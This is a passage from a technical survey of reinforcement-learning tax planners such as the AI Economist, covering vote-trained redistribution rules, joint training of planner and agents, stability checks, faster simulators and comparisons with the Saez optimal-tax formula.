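Each rule has a drawback when the head player has 10 coins and the others have 2. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins. The libertarian rule pays the head player 16 and the others 3.2 each, which preserves the initial inequality. Both egalitarian rules pay everyone 6.4, so the head player loses 3.6 coins. If the head player contributes nothing and the others still contribute everything, the fund is only 9.6. Equal shares then give the head player 2.4, while the liberal egalitarian rule gives the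 head player nothing and the others 3.2 each. Under both rules the head player does better by keeping the coins, which leaves the others with a much smaller fund.

Training a planner directly on people would have taken too long, so the team used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train neural networks that imitated how people played. The team also modelled how people voted. A player's vote depended mainly on their payout relative to the coins they started with. The planner then learned to win as many of these virtual players' votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among a wide range of hand-designed rules.

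The objective in this design still weights players differently, but the weights come from data on how people voted. When two rules are about equally attractive, an extra coin changes the vote of a virtual player with 2 coins five times as much as it changes the vote of one with 10. This is close to weighting players by the inverse of their income.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted on which to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

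| Rival of the vote-trained rule | Votes for the vote-trained rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested agents | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The human referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was modest, even though the planner had trained against that rule. In the most unequal games, the winning rule received 47.4% of the votes, a statistical tie.

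The comparison with self-interested agents matters most for the AI Economist because its agents are also self-interested learners. A planner trained on such agents learned to pay mainly the three tail players, perhaps because that could win three of the four votes. But human head players soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. When all players started equal, the two planners' rules did about equally well. Self-interested agents were therefore a poor substitute for people when players started unequal, and inequality is what income tax is meant to correct.

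### Is that democracy?

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI". They describe the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that democracy is more than finding the most popular policy, and that it also needs leaders who take responsibility, organisations that speak for groups, and debate in which people may change their minds. They make a similar objection to Zheng and colleagues' claim that releasing open-source code could "democratize policymaking".

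Renaming the method would answer much of this criticism. The objection about debate is more serious, because a planner that learns from past votes treats preferences as fixed. A head player who might accept a higher contribution after hearing the other players' arguments has no way to hear them.

Koster and colleagues acknowledged that majority voting can favour the many over the few, and suggested adding protection for minorities to the objective. They also wrote that they did not support "AI government" and that elected people should still decide which policies to implement. The players in their experiment did not know whether a person or a program had set the rule, so the votes don't show whether people would accept a program in that role.

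In their review *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) largely concede the objection, writing that learning from votes allows "only a limited version of democracy". They hope that language technology will let people deliberate as well as vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) have since asked whether AI could help with democratic deliberation on a large scale.

The review also describes a later version of the method, HCMD-zero, which needs no hand-designed rival. It starts with a random rule, and people play two games under it. Because chance makes the games turn out differently, people prefer one to the other, and the planner uses their votes to improve the rule. The next group plays under the improved rule. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong human-designed rules.

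Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train the planner may try to steer the planner. The voting procedure removed any reason to vote strategically within a single game, but a taxpayer who expects to live under the final rule for years has a much larger stake.

### Voting on the goal

Zhang and colleagues propose Social Environment Design, in which citizens vote on the planner's goal and the planner works out the rules. In each round, people report their values, and a voting rule uses the reports to select a social welfare function from a list. The planner then looks for the rules that score highest on that function, and people live under those rules for a while before the next vote. Each round starts where the last one ended, and limiting how far the planner may move from existing rules can prevent abrupt changes.

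This division of labour is appealing because few voters could judge a schedule of seven tax rates, but most have an opinion on how much inequality is acceptable. The voting rule could also protect minorities, since it need not be a simple majority. But choosing a goal is not necessarily easier than choosing a policy. A voter who likes the sound of "equality times productivity" is unlikely to realise that it gives no weight to the richest person's income. Voters would probably need to see what each formula implies for particular people, as in the table of objectives above.

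The design also lets the planner's own preferences count in the vote. Zhang and colleagues say these preferences could express a moral standard or a seller's purely selfish aim of raising revenue. A government could use the same option to outweigh its citizens' votes.

Zhang and colleagues' proposal is so far a research agenda. They released code for an example game but reported no results from it. In the game, agents pick apples, which stop growing back in an area if someone strips it bare. A planner taxes the harvest in three brackets and shares out the revenue equally. The planner's objective combines the total harvest with the harvest of the worst-off agent.

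The agents do not vote. Each has a fixed level of selfishness, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the average level sets the weight on the total harvest. With many agents, that average will nearly always be close to 0.5, so the goal will hardly vary. The assumption that selfish people want a larger total is also doubtful. Of the four agents with 100, 200, 300 and 1,400 coins, three gain from the 50% tax if output does not fall, so a selfish voter among them would choose redistribution.

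## Training the agents and the government together

To write the two-level problem in symbols, let p be the planner's strategy and s the strategies of all the agents. W(p, s) is the average social welfare over an episode, and U_i(p, s) is the average utility of agent i. Each side then has its own task:

Planner: choose p to maximise W(p, s*(p))

Agents: in s*(p), every agent i maximises U_i, given p and the other agents' strategies

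The term s*(p) stands for the agents' best responses to p. Finding it exactly would take a complete training run for every p the planner considers. Zheng and colleagues instead train the agents and the planner together, so the planner improves W(p, s), where s is whatever the agents have learned so far. The quality of the resulting taxes depends on how closely s matches s*(p), and much of the training procedure aims to keep the two close.

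### Why learning together is unstable

The introduction's economy of a builder and a gatherer illustrates the danger. The table shows its equality-times-productivity score before and after the builder reacts to a tax.

| Tax rate | Score while the builder still earns 100 | Score once the builder has adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 72 | 56 |
| 80% | 104 | 40 |

A planner that scores the rates too early will choose 80%, although 40% is the best of the three. When the builder cuts back, the score collapses and the planner changes the rate again. The builder has to adjust to the new rate, and what it learned under the old one may be wrong.

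*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in a run of Gather-Trade-Build that used the paper's own planner. After 1,300 episodes, the planner was taxing skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were nearly equal, and welfare peaked. The agents then learned that earning more no longer benefited them, and output fell to its lowest point at about episode 8,900. It recovered only after the planner had changed its tax rates.

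### How a strategy improves

The agents and the planner all learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), where "policy" again means a strategy. PPO builds on a simpler rule called the policy gradient. Write π(a|o) for the probability that a network gives to action a after observation o. The simpler rule is

change in the network's weights ∝ average of (reward that followed a) × (gradient of log π(a|o))

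Moving the weights along the gradient makes action *a* more likely, and a higher reward moves them further in that direction.

PPO changes this rule in two ways. It first replaces the raw reward with the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. For this, each actor also learns a value function V, which forecasts future reward from the current observation. The surprise at step t is

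δ_t = r_t + γ V(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t)

and the advantage adds up this surprise and later ones with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Zheng and colleagues set γ to 0.998 and λ to 0.98, so a prediction error 31 steps after an action counts half as much as an immediate one. The planner sets its tax rates almost 100 steps before it collects the tax, so an error at collection has only about a ninth of the weight. Its training therefore depends heavily on the forecasts of its value function.

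PPO's second change limits how far a strategy can move at once. Let q be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min( q × A, clip(q, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A )

where "clip" means that any q outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. A typical ε is 0.2, the value in *JaxMARL-BC*. Suppose an agent built a house when its strategy gave that action a probability of 10%, and the advantage was positive. Raising the probability improves the objective up to 12%, and nothing is gained beyond that. If the advantage was negative, the objective stops improving once the probability has fallen to 8%. The limit is sensible because the data came from the old strategy and become less informative as the new one moves away from it.

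### One iteration, repeated for a billion steps

Zheng and colleagues run 30 copies of the world in parallel. In each training iteration, every copy advances by 200 steps, which is two tax years. The networks then learn from the resulting 6,000 steps, and the next iteration starts with the improved strategies. The agents' shared network learns from everybody's experience. The settings for the four-agent game, mostly from the 2021 preprint, are:

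| Per iteration | Agents | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 24,000 | 60 |
| Network updates | 40 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Weight on randomness | 0.025 | 0.125 |

The planner makes few decisions because it sets rates only on the first step of each tax year. At every other step, the program allows it only to do nothing. Each planner update therefore uses data from only about 15 of the 1.8 billion possible tax schedules. The agents get ten times as many updates, with a learning rate three times as high, which helps them keep up with changes in the tax.

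Zheng and colleagues give the agent batch size as 400 decisions in the text of both papers but as 600 in the 2021 table. Only 600 is consistent with 40 updates, since 24,000 / 600 = 40.

Training has two phases. The agents first learn from scratch in a world without taxes, then keep learning for another billion steps while the planner sets taxes. Zheng and colleagues give the length of the first phase as 50 million steps in the text of both papers, but as 25 million in the table of the 2021 preprint. Checking that the agents have stopped improving is safer than relying on either number. In the 2020 experiments, the second phase used only 400 million samples, from 60 copies of the world.

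A run of a billion steps contains a million episodes and ten million tax years, so the planner sets its rates about ten million times. Zheng and colleagues write that the method compares "billions of economic designs", a figure that seems to refer to steps rather than tax schedules.

### Three curricula

On its own, this procedure tends to fail. Zheng and colleagues stabilise it with three curricula, which start training on an easy version of the problem and gradually make it harder.

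The first curriculum applies to labour in phase one. Many actions require labour but few earn anything, and an untrained agent does not know which ones do. An agent that walked at every step of an episode would add 210 to its labour and need about 740 coins to make up for it, or 33 houses at the highest payout in the four-agent game. Because an agent that does nothing loses nothing, untrained agents can learn to stand still and then never find out that building is worthwhile. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues start with a low penalty for labour and raise it gradually.

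The second curriculum is a cap on tax rates at the start of phase two. An untrained planner picks rates more or less at random, including rates close to 100%, which take away nearly all the reward for work and might lead agents that had learned to build to stop. The cap starts at 10%, which leaves the planner a choice of 0%, 5% or 10% in each bracket. It rose to 100% over 27 million steps in the 2021 settings, and reached 100% by 54 million samples in 2020.

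The third curriculum keeps the planner's choices random for a while. Its training objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a strategy is:

entropy = −(average of log π(a|o))

For one tax bracket, the planner can set one of 21 rates or leave the rate unchanged, which gives it 22 options. The entropy of its choice is log 22, or about 3.1, if it picks each option with equal probability, and 0 if it always picks the same one. A large entropy bonus at the start of phase two keeps the planner's choices close to random, then shrinks over 50 million steps.

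This prevents the planner from settling on rates that only suit untrained agents. It also lets the agents' network learn a response to each kind of tax schedule, because the agents observe the current rates while those rates vary at random. When the planner starts to choose rates deliberately, the agents can react to a change without first having to learn how. In terms of the two-level problem, the network has learned an approximation of s*(p) for many different p.

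The agents have an entropy bonus too, so that they continue to try new things.

### What failure looks like

Even with all three curricula, welfare does not rise steadily. In the four-agent experiments, it fell at the start of phase two, while the cap was rising and the rates were still random. It began to climb at roughly 30 million steps, when the planner started optimising, but still swung widely early in training.

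When the entropy bonus shrank too quickly, the planner started learning too early and failed to improve welfare at all. The agents were still behaving badly for reasons unrelated to the tax, so the planner could learn little about its tax rates from its scores. In this case, welfare drops when taxes are introduced and never recovers during training. If the agents have instead largely stopped working, there are hardly any trades or new houses, and incomes are close to zero. Plotting activity as well as welfare helps tell these two failures apart.

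The curricula add settings, such as how fast each one runs, which Zheng and colleagues tuned partly by hand. Yang and colleagues criticise the curricula as difficult to tune. They rebuilt the core of the AI Economist from the available information and trained it with a curriculum, but it never overtook the US tax schedule. In the same comparison, one of the four runs of their own planner had a sudden drop in welfare at around episode 150,000.

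This is weak evidence against the original result. Yang and colleagues used a smaller map and episodes of 100 steps instead of 1,000, so their 200,000 episodes came to 20 million steps. Zheng and colleagues used more steps than that just to raise the tax cap. But the comparison suggests that the method is fragile, and that copying the general approach without the exact training schedule may not be enough.

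### Do separate runs agree?

Zheng and colleagues' main evidence that training converges is that repeated runs find similar taxes. They ran five or ten random seeds in each of 12 settings (six worlds, each with two objectives) and compared the learned tax schedules. The median distance between two schedules was 0.15 within a setting and 0.57 across settings. If the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the seven rates, 0.15 corresponds to a gap of about 6 percentage points in every bracket, and 0.57 to about 22 points. In 98% of comparisons, two runs from the same setting were closer than two runs from different settings.

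So the learned schedules depend on the world and the objective, and are not mainly luck. But agreement between runs does not prove that they reached a Stackelberg equilibrium, because all the runs use the same procedure and could share its errors. For example, ten planners that scored the builder's taxes too early would all make the same mistake of choosing 80%.

Once the planner settles on a schedule, the agents practise mostly on similar schedules, and their responses to very different ones may get worse. A better schedule could then score badly only because the agents respond to it poorly, and the planner would have no reason to switch. Zheng and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping some randomness in both the agents' and the planner's strategies throughout training, but they cannot rule it out.

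*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives two conditions that together guarantee a Stackelberg equilibrium if the leader finds its best strategy. The followers must reach their best response to every strategy the leader tries, and the leader's score must come only from play against that response. The AI Economist does not meet the first condition because its agents do not train to convergence after each change by the planner. Its planner also seems to collect rewards while the agents are still learning, which would break the second. The learned taxes may therefore be close to the best ones, but no theorem guarantees it.

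There can also be more than one s*(p). If two agents are equally skilled, the first might end up selling wood and the second stone, or the reverse, and the planner's best tax could depend on which happens. Gerstgrasser and Parkes therefore define the equilibrium relative to a particular method of finding the followers' response.

### Exploitability

Exploitability is a more direct test than agreement between runs. It is the most that one agent could gain by changing its strategy while everybody else, including the planner, keeps theirs:

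exploitability of agent i = (highest U_i that any strategy could reach against the others) − (current U_i)

If no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, the agents are best-responding to the planner and to one another. To measure the possible gain, researchers freeze all the networks, train one agent further against them and record how much its reward increases. If the agents share a network, the agent being trained needs its own copy, or all of them would change together.

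Rawat reports that Curry and colleagues (2022) ran this check on a larger economy that included firms. Rawat describes such measurements as upper bounds, but they should be lower bounds. Suppose an agent has a utility of 100 and the best strategy would give it 110. If retraining finds only a strategy worth 106, the measured exploitability is 6, while the true figure is 10. A low measured value can therefore mean that the agents are close to equilibrium or that the search was poor.

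Exploitability can also rank learning methods differently from the reward curves that researchers usually plot. Rawat compared two methods in a game where a crowd tries to move together. The method with the higher average return (−1,021 against −1,187) also had the higher exploitability (87 against 60), so its agents had more to gain by changing strategy.

The test checks only the agents. To check the planner, researchers would have to fix other tax schedules, retrain the agents under each one and confirm that none gives higher welfare. They could not do this for all 1.8 billion schedules, but they could check whether a small change would help, because moving a single rate up or down by five points gives at most 14 other schedules. Zheng and colleagues instead based their case for convergence on similar schedules and stable welfare.

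### Alternatives to joint training

The most obvious alternative is to retrain the agents fully after each change by the planner, as the two-level problem literally describes. This satisfies both of Gerstgrasser and Parkes's conditions but requires far more training. A billion steps make up about 167,000 iterations. If the agents needed 25 million steps to adapt before each one, training would take about 4 trillion steps, more than 4,000 times as many. Agents that started from their previous strategies would adapt faster, but the total would still be very large.

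Gerstgrasser and Parkes also show that this nested approach must be set up carefully. When the leader learns by reinforcement, they split each training episode into two parts. In the first, the followers work out their response by observing what the leader does in various situations, and the leader receives no reward. In the second, everyone plays the real game and the leader receives its reward.

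Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that learning can fail if training skips the first part and the followers respond perfectly from the start. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A leader can secure cooperation by threatening to punish any defection. But if the follower always cooperates in response, no one defects, so the leader never practises the punishment its strategy depends on. A tax planner could have the same problem if its strategy included responses to incomes that no agent ever earned.

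Their own method avoids retraining. They first train a follower against a different random leader in every episode, and give it the leader's answers to a fixed list of questions, such as "how do you act if the opponent defected?" The follower learns to respond well to any leader it can identify from the answers. They then train the leader against this follower, and the leader answers the questions at the start of each episode. On 12 simple two-player games, the method needed about 50,000 steps, while an earlier method that reached similar scores used 1.28 billion.

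Gerstgrasser and Parkes regard the AI Economist's random taxes as a rudimentary version of the same idea, since its agents also learn to respond to many tax schedules that they can observe. A few questions are enough to describe a leader's strategy in a game with two actions and a memory of one round. But the AI Economist's planner can set new rates every year in response to incomes, prices and possessions, so its seven current tax rates do not fully describe its strategy.

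Yang and colleagues take a different approach, in which the planner calculates how its taxes will change what the agents learn. A standard planner learns from the welfare of the current episode, but its taxes affect the agents' strategies only in later ones. Yang and colleagues' planner works in a loop:

1. The agents play an episode under the current taxes.
2. Each agent updates its strategy, and the planner keeps track of how that update depended on the taxes.
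3. The agents play another episode with their new strategies.
4. The planner works out how a small change in taxes would have changed the updates, and how that would have changed welfare in the new episode. It then adjusts the taxes in the direction that raises welfare.

In symbols, with θ_i for the weights of agent i's network after the update and η for the weights of the planner's network, the fourth step follows the chain rule:

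dW/dη = sum over agents of (dθ_i/dη) × (dW/dθ_i)

The method is called meta-gradient learning because it takes a gradient through another learner's gradient step. Yang and colleagues tested it on a small game in which five agents want to leave a room. Leaving is worth 10 points, but the door opens only if two agents pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 point for doing so. The planner can offer rewards for pulling it. In the best case, the planner gives out just over 2 points in rewards and the group nets almost 26. The meta-gradient planner came close to that result. A standard planner solved the game in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for its settings.

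In Gather-Trade-Build, the meta-gradient planner needed no curriculum and produced higher welfare than both the US schedule and the rebuilt AI Economist. The gain came from higher output, as equality was lower than under the US schedule. Yang and colleagues explain that the lead was smaller than in the lever game because agents in Gather-Trade-Build earn something under almost any tax, so a standard planner always gets some feedback.

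These results come from only four runs per method and 20 million steps. The planner looks just one update ahead, which may be why it pursued the early peak at episode 1,300. It also needs access to the internals of the agents' networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a planner could instead use models that imitate the agents, but the quality of the taxes would then depend on how accurate those models are.

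Other researchers have kept the leader-and-follower structure. Some have each agent respond to the population's average behaviour, which makes much larger populations feasible, and others replace the planner's network with a language model.

### Faster simulators

It is unclear how much computing the original experiments used. Rawat puts it at several thousand GPU-hours, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 CPUs that Zheng and colleagues list in the 2021 preprint. Either way, simulating a billion steps of a grid world is slow on ordinary processors. Traditional setups also lose time copying data between the CPU, which runs the world, and the GPU, which runs the neural networks.

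*WarpDrive* (2021) runs both the simulation and the training on a single GPU. It ran 2.9 million steps a second on 2,000 copies of a simple game of tag with 1,000 agents in each, at least 100 times as many as a CPU version. At that speed, a billion steps would take about six minutes. Gather-Trade-Build would run more slowly because it has a market, a map and several kinds of action.

Ponse and colleagues cut training from days to minutes by writing EconoJax in JAX, a Python library that compiles programs to run on a GPU. *JaxMARL-BC* (October 2026) uses JAX for a standard model of households that save and consume. Training 10 households took 22 seconds on a GPU instead of about 28 minutes with the earlier CPU program, and training 500 took 36 seconds instead of 7.2 hours. The speed-up ranged from 75 to 724 times. The largest run had 200,000 households.

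Most of this gain came from the software. On a CPU, the new program was already 94 to 179 times faster than the old one, and moving it to a GPU made it at most 7.7 times faster still. With 10 or 20 households, it ran faster on the CPU than on the GPU. Researchers simulating economies of four or ten agents may therefore gain more speed from rewriting their simulator than from buying better hardware.

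The *JaxMARL-BC* team describes training time with a simple formula:

time ≈ D × (τ + W/P)

D is the number of stages that must run in sequence, such as the steps of an episode. W is the number of agents times the number of parallel copies, P is the number of agent decisions the chip can process per second, and τ is the fixed time needed to launch a stage. While W is small, most of the time goes to launching stages, so extra agents or copies add little. Going from one agent to about 1,000 raised the time from 18 to 48 seconds. Above about 10,000, time grows in proportion to W. Parallel hardware cannot reduce D, because the second year of an economy cannot start before the first has ended.

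Faster training makes the more rigorous methods practical. *JaxMARL-BC* completed 110 training runs in about two hours, which would have taken the older program more than a month. If retraining the agents took 30 seconds, as it did with 200 households, a planner could make 1,000 fully nested updates in a little over eight hours, and measuring exploitability would add only minutes. However, *JaxMARL-BC* has no planner, map or trade between households, and its runs would be too short for agents that have to discover a market on their own.

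## Checking the method against tax theory

No theorem guarantees that joint training finds the best taxes, so Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with the Saez tax, whose rates come from economic theory. They first used a very simple economy that meets the theory's assumptions, where a good planner should arrive at the same rates. They then used Gather-Trade-Build, which breaks those assumptions, so the planner could do better than the Saez tax.

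### The Saez formula

Saez (2000), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, the working paper behind the 2001 article, built the formula from quantities that a government can in principle measure. In the version that Zheng and colleagues use, the best marginal rate at income z is

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(z) | Average value the government places on a coin for people who earn more than z. A coin that everyone shares equally has a value of 1. |
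| a(z) | Number of people who earn about z, relative to the number who earn more. In symbols, it is z × f(z) / (1 − F(z)), where f is the density of incomes and F(z) is the share of people who earn less than z. |
| e(z) | Elasticity of income at z. |

The rate falls when any of the three rises.

The formula is derived by asking whether a small rate rise would do any good. Suppose 1,000 people earn more than 100 coins, and the government raises the marginal rate by one percentage point only on income between 100 and 110 coins. Let G be 0.25 and a be 1.5.

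Two of the tax rise's three effects together produce a gain of about 75 coins. Nearly everyone with an income above 100 coins pays 0.1 coins more, which raises about 100 coins. This makes them worse off, but the government values their coins at only a quarter of the average, so it counts their loss as about 25.

The third effect is the change in behaviour. With a = 1.5, there are about 15 people for each coin of income around 100, so about 150 people earn between 100 and 110. Only these people keep less of their next coin than before. If the current rate is 36.5%, they keep 63.5%, and a one-point rise in the rate cuts that share by about 1.6%. With an elasticity of 0.87, their incomes fall by about 1.4 coins each. The government loses 36.5% of that, or about 0.5 coins per person and 75 coins in total. The 150 people lose almost nothing by cutting back, because the last coin they earned was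 only just worth the effort.

At a rate of 36.5%, the gain and loss are equal, so that is the best rate. The government should raise a rate of 20%, where the loss would be about 33 coins and smaller than the gain, and lower a rate of 50%, where the loss would be about 131 coins and larger than the gain. The formula gives the same answer directly, as 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.5 × 0.87) is 0.365.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

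| Elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Best rate with G = 0.25 and a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.287 | Neisser's average for income before deductions | 64% |
| 0.403 | Neisser's average for income after deductions | 55% |
| 0.87 | Regression in Gather-Trade-Build | 36% |
| 3 | Value that works best in Gather-Trade-Build | 14% |

The income distribution matters as much. For the top bracket, Zheng and colleagues set a to m / (m − 510), where m is the average income in the bracket and 510 coins is its lower limit. A value of 1.5 means top earners make three times the limit on average, or 1,530 coins. But the cap on skills in Gather-Trade-Build leaves few very high incomes. If top earners averaged 600 coins, a would be about 6.7, and the best rate at an elasticity of 0.87 would drop from 36% to 11%. The income above the limit would be small compared with the income that could be lost if top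 earners worked less. This is why the Saez tax in Gather-Trade-Build mostly sets lower rates on higher incomes.

Saez also distinguished two elasticities. The uncompensated one includes the extra work people do because a tax has made them poorer, and the compensated one leaves it out. The formula above uses a single elasticity, so it is exact only if becoming poorer does not by itself change how much people work.

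### An economy with a known answer

The simple economy has 100 agents, and each makes one choice, how many hours to work, up to a maximum of 100. An agent's skill is its hourly wage, which ranges from 1.24 to 159.1. The planner first sets the tax rates, in steps of five percentage points, and the agents then choose their hours. Income is hours times wage, and each agent's utility is

income after tax and redistribution − 0.0005 × hours^3.5

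There is no trade and no second year, and no agent's best choice depends on what the others do.

The elasticity in this economy follows from the utility formula. An agent should work until the after-tax pay for one more hour equals the cost of the effort. Ignoring the agent's tiny share of its own tax, this gives

hours = ((1 − τ) × wage / 0.00175)^0.4

If the share of income that agents keep rises by 1%, their hours and incomes rise by about 0.4%, so the elasticity is 0.4 for everyone. Without a tax, the most skilled agent works about 96 hours and earns about 15,300, while the least skilled works about 14 hours and earns 17. A 50% flat tax would cut both agents' hours by about a quarter. Utility is linear in income, so becoming poorer does not make anyone work more. The formula's assumptions therefore hold.

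Zheng and colleagues trained the planner with five random seeds. Without being given the Saez formula or the elasticity, it learned nearly the same schedule as the Saez tax and achieved about the same welfare. The free market and the US schedule produced substantially lower welfare. A planner that evaluated its rates before the agents had adjusted to them would not have found this schedule, so the result is good evidence that joint training can work.

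The match in schedules is stronger evidence than the match in welfare, because welfare changes little near the best tax. For example, the flat tax that raises the most revenue in this economy is about 71%, but a 61% tax would still raise about 97% as much. A planner could therefore set a tax ten points away from the best one and still get a nearly perfect score.

The team also reports that the welfare difference between the two taxes was not statistically significant. With only five seeds, this is weak evidence that the taxes produce equal welfare, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. It would be better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is very likely smaller.

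The comparison also depends partly on the simulation, because Zheng and colleagues tried several elasticities for the Saez tax and kept the one that gave the highest simulated welfare. Anyone repeating the test can check that the best elasticity is near 0.4. If it is not, there is probably a mistake in the agents' training or in the implementation of the formula.

The test also leaves out most of what makes Gather-Trade-Build hard, since the agents do not have to discover that houses earn money, find trading partners or plan over ten tax years. The result shows that the method can solve an easy problem, but not that it finds the best tax in a harder economy. The test does not measure whether either economy resembles a real one.

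### Between one step and a thousand

The team went straight from an economy with one step to one with 1,000. A two-step economy would be a natural test in between, because dynamic tax theory has concrete results there. For economies with more steps, theorists have derived partial results, such as the tax rate on the most skilled person or how much a tax should distort saving. A learned tax schedule could be compared with these results even where no complete solution exists.

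Rawat made this kind of comparison for a problem without a government. A single household decides how much to consume and invest over 200 periods, while productivity varies at random. Economists can solve this problem by value function iteration, a numerical method that computes the best choice at each point on a grid of possible situations.

| Method | Average score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
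| Value function iteration | 45.86 | 14 seconds |
| PPO, the learning method of the AI Economist | 45.82 | 33 seconds per seed |
| DDPG, another reinforcement learning method | 45.17 | 579 seconds per seed |

PPO came very close to the numerical solution, so it can handle decisions over time. But it took longer than the numerical method and did not beat it, and DDPG was slower and worse. Reinforcement learning has an advantage only in problems that are too complex for the numerical method. Two-level tax problems with trade are probably among them, but nobody has a correct answer to compare those results with.

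### Which elasticity should the Saez tax use?

In Gather-Trade-Build, no formula gives the elasticity, so Zheng and colleagues had to estimate it. They trained agents under a series of flat taxes and recorded total income Z at each rate τ. They then fitted a straight line:

log Z = e × log(1 − τ) + constant

The slope was about 0.87. By that estimate, a flat tax of 50% would reduce total income to about 55% of its untaxed level.

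But the Saez tax did not do well with this elasticity. The team therefore trained agents to convergence under the Saez tax with a range of elasticities, and found that welfare was highest at about 3 for both of the planner's objectives. An elasticity of 3 would mean that a 50% tax cuts total income to an eighth of its untaxed level, which contradicts the regression. The value is better understood as a setting that corrects for something missing from the formula than as a measurement of how agents respond.

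Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to trade. The formula assumes that a change in one person's behaviour does not affect anyone else's income. In the four-agent game, only the most skilled builder pays the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, the builder buys less wood and stone, so prices fall and the two least skilled agents earn less.

To estimate roughly how large this effect could be, suppose the builder responds to a 36% tax by building one fewer house, worth 22 coins, and would have paid two gatherers 4 coins each for the materials. Total income falls by 22 coins, so the government loses about 8 coins in revenue. The formula includes this loss if the elasticity comes from the regression on total income. But if the gatherers cannot sell the materials to anyone else, they also lose about 5 coins after tax, and the formula has no term for that.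 Under equality times productivity, the coins of the two poorest agents have weights of 2 and 4/3, so those 5 coins count as about 8.5, roughly as much as the lost revenue.

Correcting for this would double the elasticity, from 0.87 to about 1.8. Trade can therefore plausibly explain much of the gap but, on these numbers, not all of it.

Part of the rest may come from the regression. Under a flat tax, an agent gains nothing by moving income from one year to another, because every coin is taxed at the same rate every year. Under a schedule with brackets, agents can lower their tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Zheng and colleagues saw this behaviour under the Saez tax in 2020. Experiments with flat taxes cannot detect this behaviour, so they may understate how strongly agents respond to the Saez tax.

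A single elasticity can also give the wrong tax rate for real taxpayers, because it combines responses that have different effects on everyone else. *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for higher earners*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, separates three responses to higher taxes: working less, shifting income between types such as wages and capital gains, and bargaining differently over pay.

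### Why the lead shrank from 16% to 12%

The planner's lead was 16% in the 2020 experiments and 12% in those of 2022. One difference between them is the elasticity used for the Saez tax. In 2020, the program re-estimated it at the start of each tax year from the 30,000 most recent incomes and the marginal rates that applied to them, rather than using a value found by search.

That method can give a badly wrong elasticity. Suppose a gatherer earns 20 coins and faces a rate of 60%, while a builder earns 200 coins and faces a rate of 30%. Neither would change their work if the rates changed, so the true elasticity is zero. But the regression gives an elasticity of about 4, because the person who keeps a larger share of their income also earns more. The builder earns more because of skill, and faces a lower rate because the schedule taxes high incomes less. If rates rose with income, the error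 would be in the opposite direction. The later regression avoids this problem by using flat taxes, so everyone faces the same rate.

The 2022 results suggest that a searched elasticity makes the Saez tax a stronger rival, since the regression estimate gave lower welfare than a value of 3. A comparison with the weaker version would have produced a lead of more than 12%. But the team changed other things too:

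| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity for the Saez tax | New estimate every tax year | Fixed, best value from a search |
| Agents' starting places | Random | Set by skill |
| Training with taxes | 400 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| Planner sees the map | Yes | No |

The longer training might have increased the planner's lead, and the new starting places could have raised or lowered it. Separating these causes would require running both versions of the Saez tax in the same world.

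### Is the formula a fair rival?

In 2022, Zheng and colleagues helped the Saez tax considerably by searching for the best elasticity for each world and each objective, which no real government could do. The tax also adapts, because the program recomputes its rates from recent incomes.

Even so, the planner has far more freedom. The search adjusts only the elasticity, and raising it lowers every rate at once. The planner can set each of its seven rates separately and change them every year. It also trains on the score used in the comparison, while the formula maximises a different one. The planner's lead therefore combines at least three advantages: learning from the simulation, choosing among more schedules, and reacting to events during an episode.

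The difference in objectives probably matters least. For the Saez tax, the team weights each income z by 1/z. Scaled to an average of 1, the weights for the four agents with 100, 200, 300 and 1,400 coins are 2.1, 1.05, 0.7 and 0.15. Equality times productivity gives similar weights of 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.

How those weights enter the formula could matter more. G must be the average weight of people with incomes above z, divided by the average weight of everyone. Zheng and colleagues describe the top bracket's G as the total weight of the incomes in it, with all weights adding up to 1. If the bracket contains 10% of incomes and 2% of the total weight, the correct G is 0.2, but their description gives 0.02, which would make the top rate too high. A researcher who implements the baseline should divide the bracket's total weight by its share of incomes.

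A more demanding comparison would be a direct search for the best seven fixed rates, retraining the agents for each candidate and using about as much computing time as the planner. If this simple search did as well, the gain would come from fitting taxes to this particular world, and there would be no need for a planner that changes rates from year to year.

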